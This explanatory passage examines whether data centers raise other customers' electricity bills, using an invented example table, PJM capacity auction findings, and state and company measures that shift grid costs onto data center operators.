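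Data centers can raise or lower other customers' bills. Much of the cost of a grid stays the same however much electricity people use, so a new customer can help pay for existing equipment. But bills can rise if the new customer requires expensive additions to the grid. The table gives an invented example of a small grid on which all customers pay the same price per kilowatt-hour.

| | Annual grid cost | Electricity sold | Cost per kilowatt-hour |
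|---|---|---|---|
| Before any data centers | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | 10.0 cents |
| Data centers use spare capacity | $1.0 billion | 12 TWh | 8.3 cents |
| Data centers require new equipment | $1.3 billion | 12 TWh | 10.8 cents |
| They require it but use half as much as planned | $1.3 billion | 11 TWh | 11.8 cents |

The evidence that data centers raise bills is strongest in regions with little spare capacity, such as PJM's, where the market monitor attributed 40% of one auction's costs to planned data centers. According to FERC (2026), PJM reported that its auction for 2027–28 left it 6.6 GW short of the capacity it needs for reliability. When supply is that tight, extra demand can raise the price paid to every power plant, and utilities pass much of that cost on to households.

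Past price increases are weaker evidence that data centers raise electricity prices. Household electricity prices rose faster than general inflation between 2019 and 2025 in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea. But according to the IEA, data centers have driven much of the growth in electricity demand in only a few countries outside the United States, such as Ireland and Malaysia. The energy crisis of 2022 and other costs must therefore explain much of the increase. These figures end before most of the costs of PJM's recent auctions reach customers, so they don't settle the dispute.

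Utilities and regulators in 24 states have approved or proposed rules to make data centers bear more of the risk. Some require a developer to provide a financial guarantee before the utility builds anything. Others set a minimum bill for up to 20 years or charge a fee for closing early. A minimum bill would help in the situation shown in the last row of the table, where the data centers use less electricity than planned but the utility still has to pay for the equipment.

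Microsoft has promised to cover the cost of the electricity infrastructure its data centers need, and several other hyperscalers have signed a federal pledge not to pass such costs on to households. Few states have written full cost recovery into law. In Georgia, legislators abandoned a bill that would have banned utilities from charging households for data center infrastructure and chose more flexible protections instead.

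The IEA expects the new rules to protect utilities but is less certain that they will protect households. Even if a data center pays for its own substation and power line, its demand can still raise the market price of electricity. Regulators also have to decide who pays for improvements that serve many customers. In PJM's region, FERC has ordered a hearing on how to divide the costs of another proposal, according to Duwve (2026).
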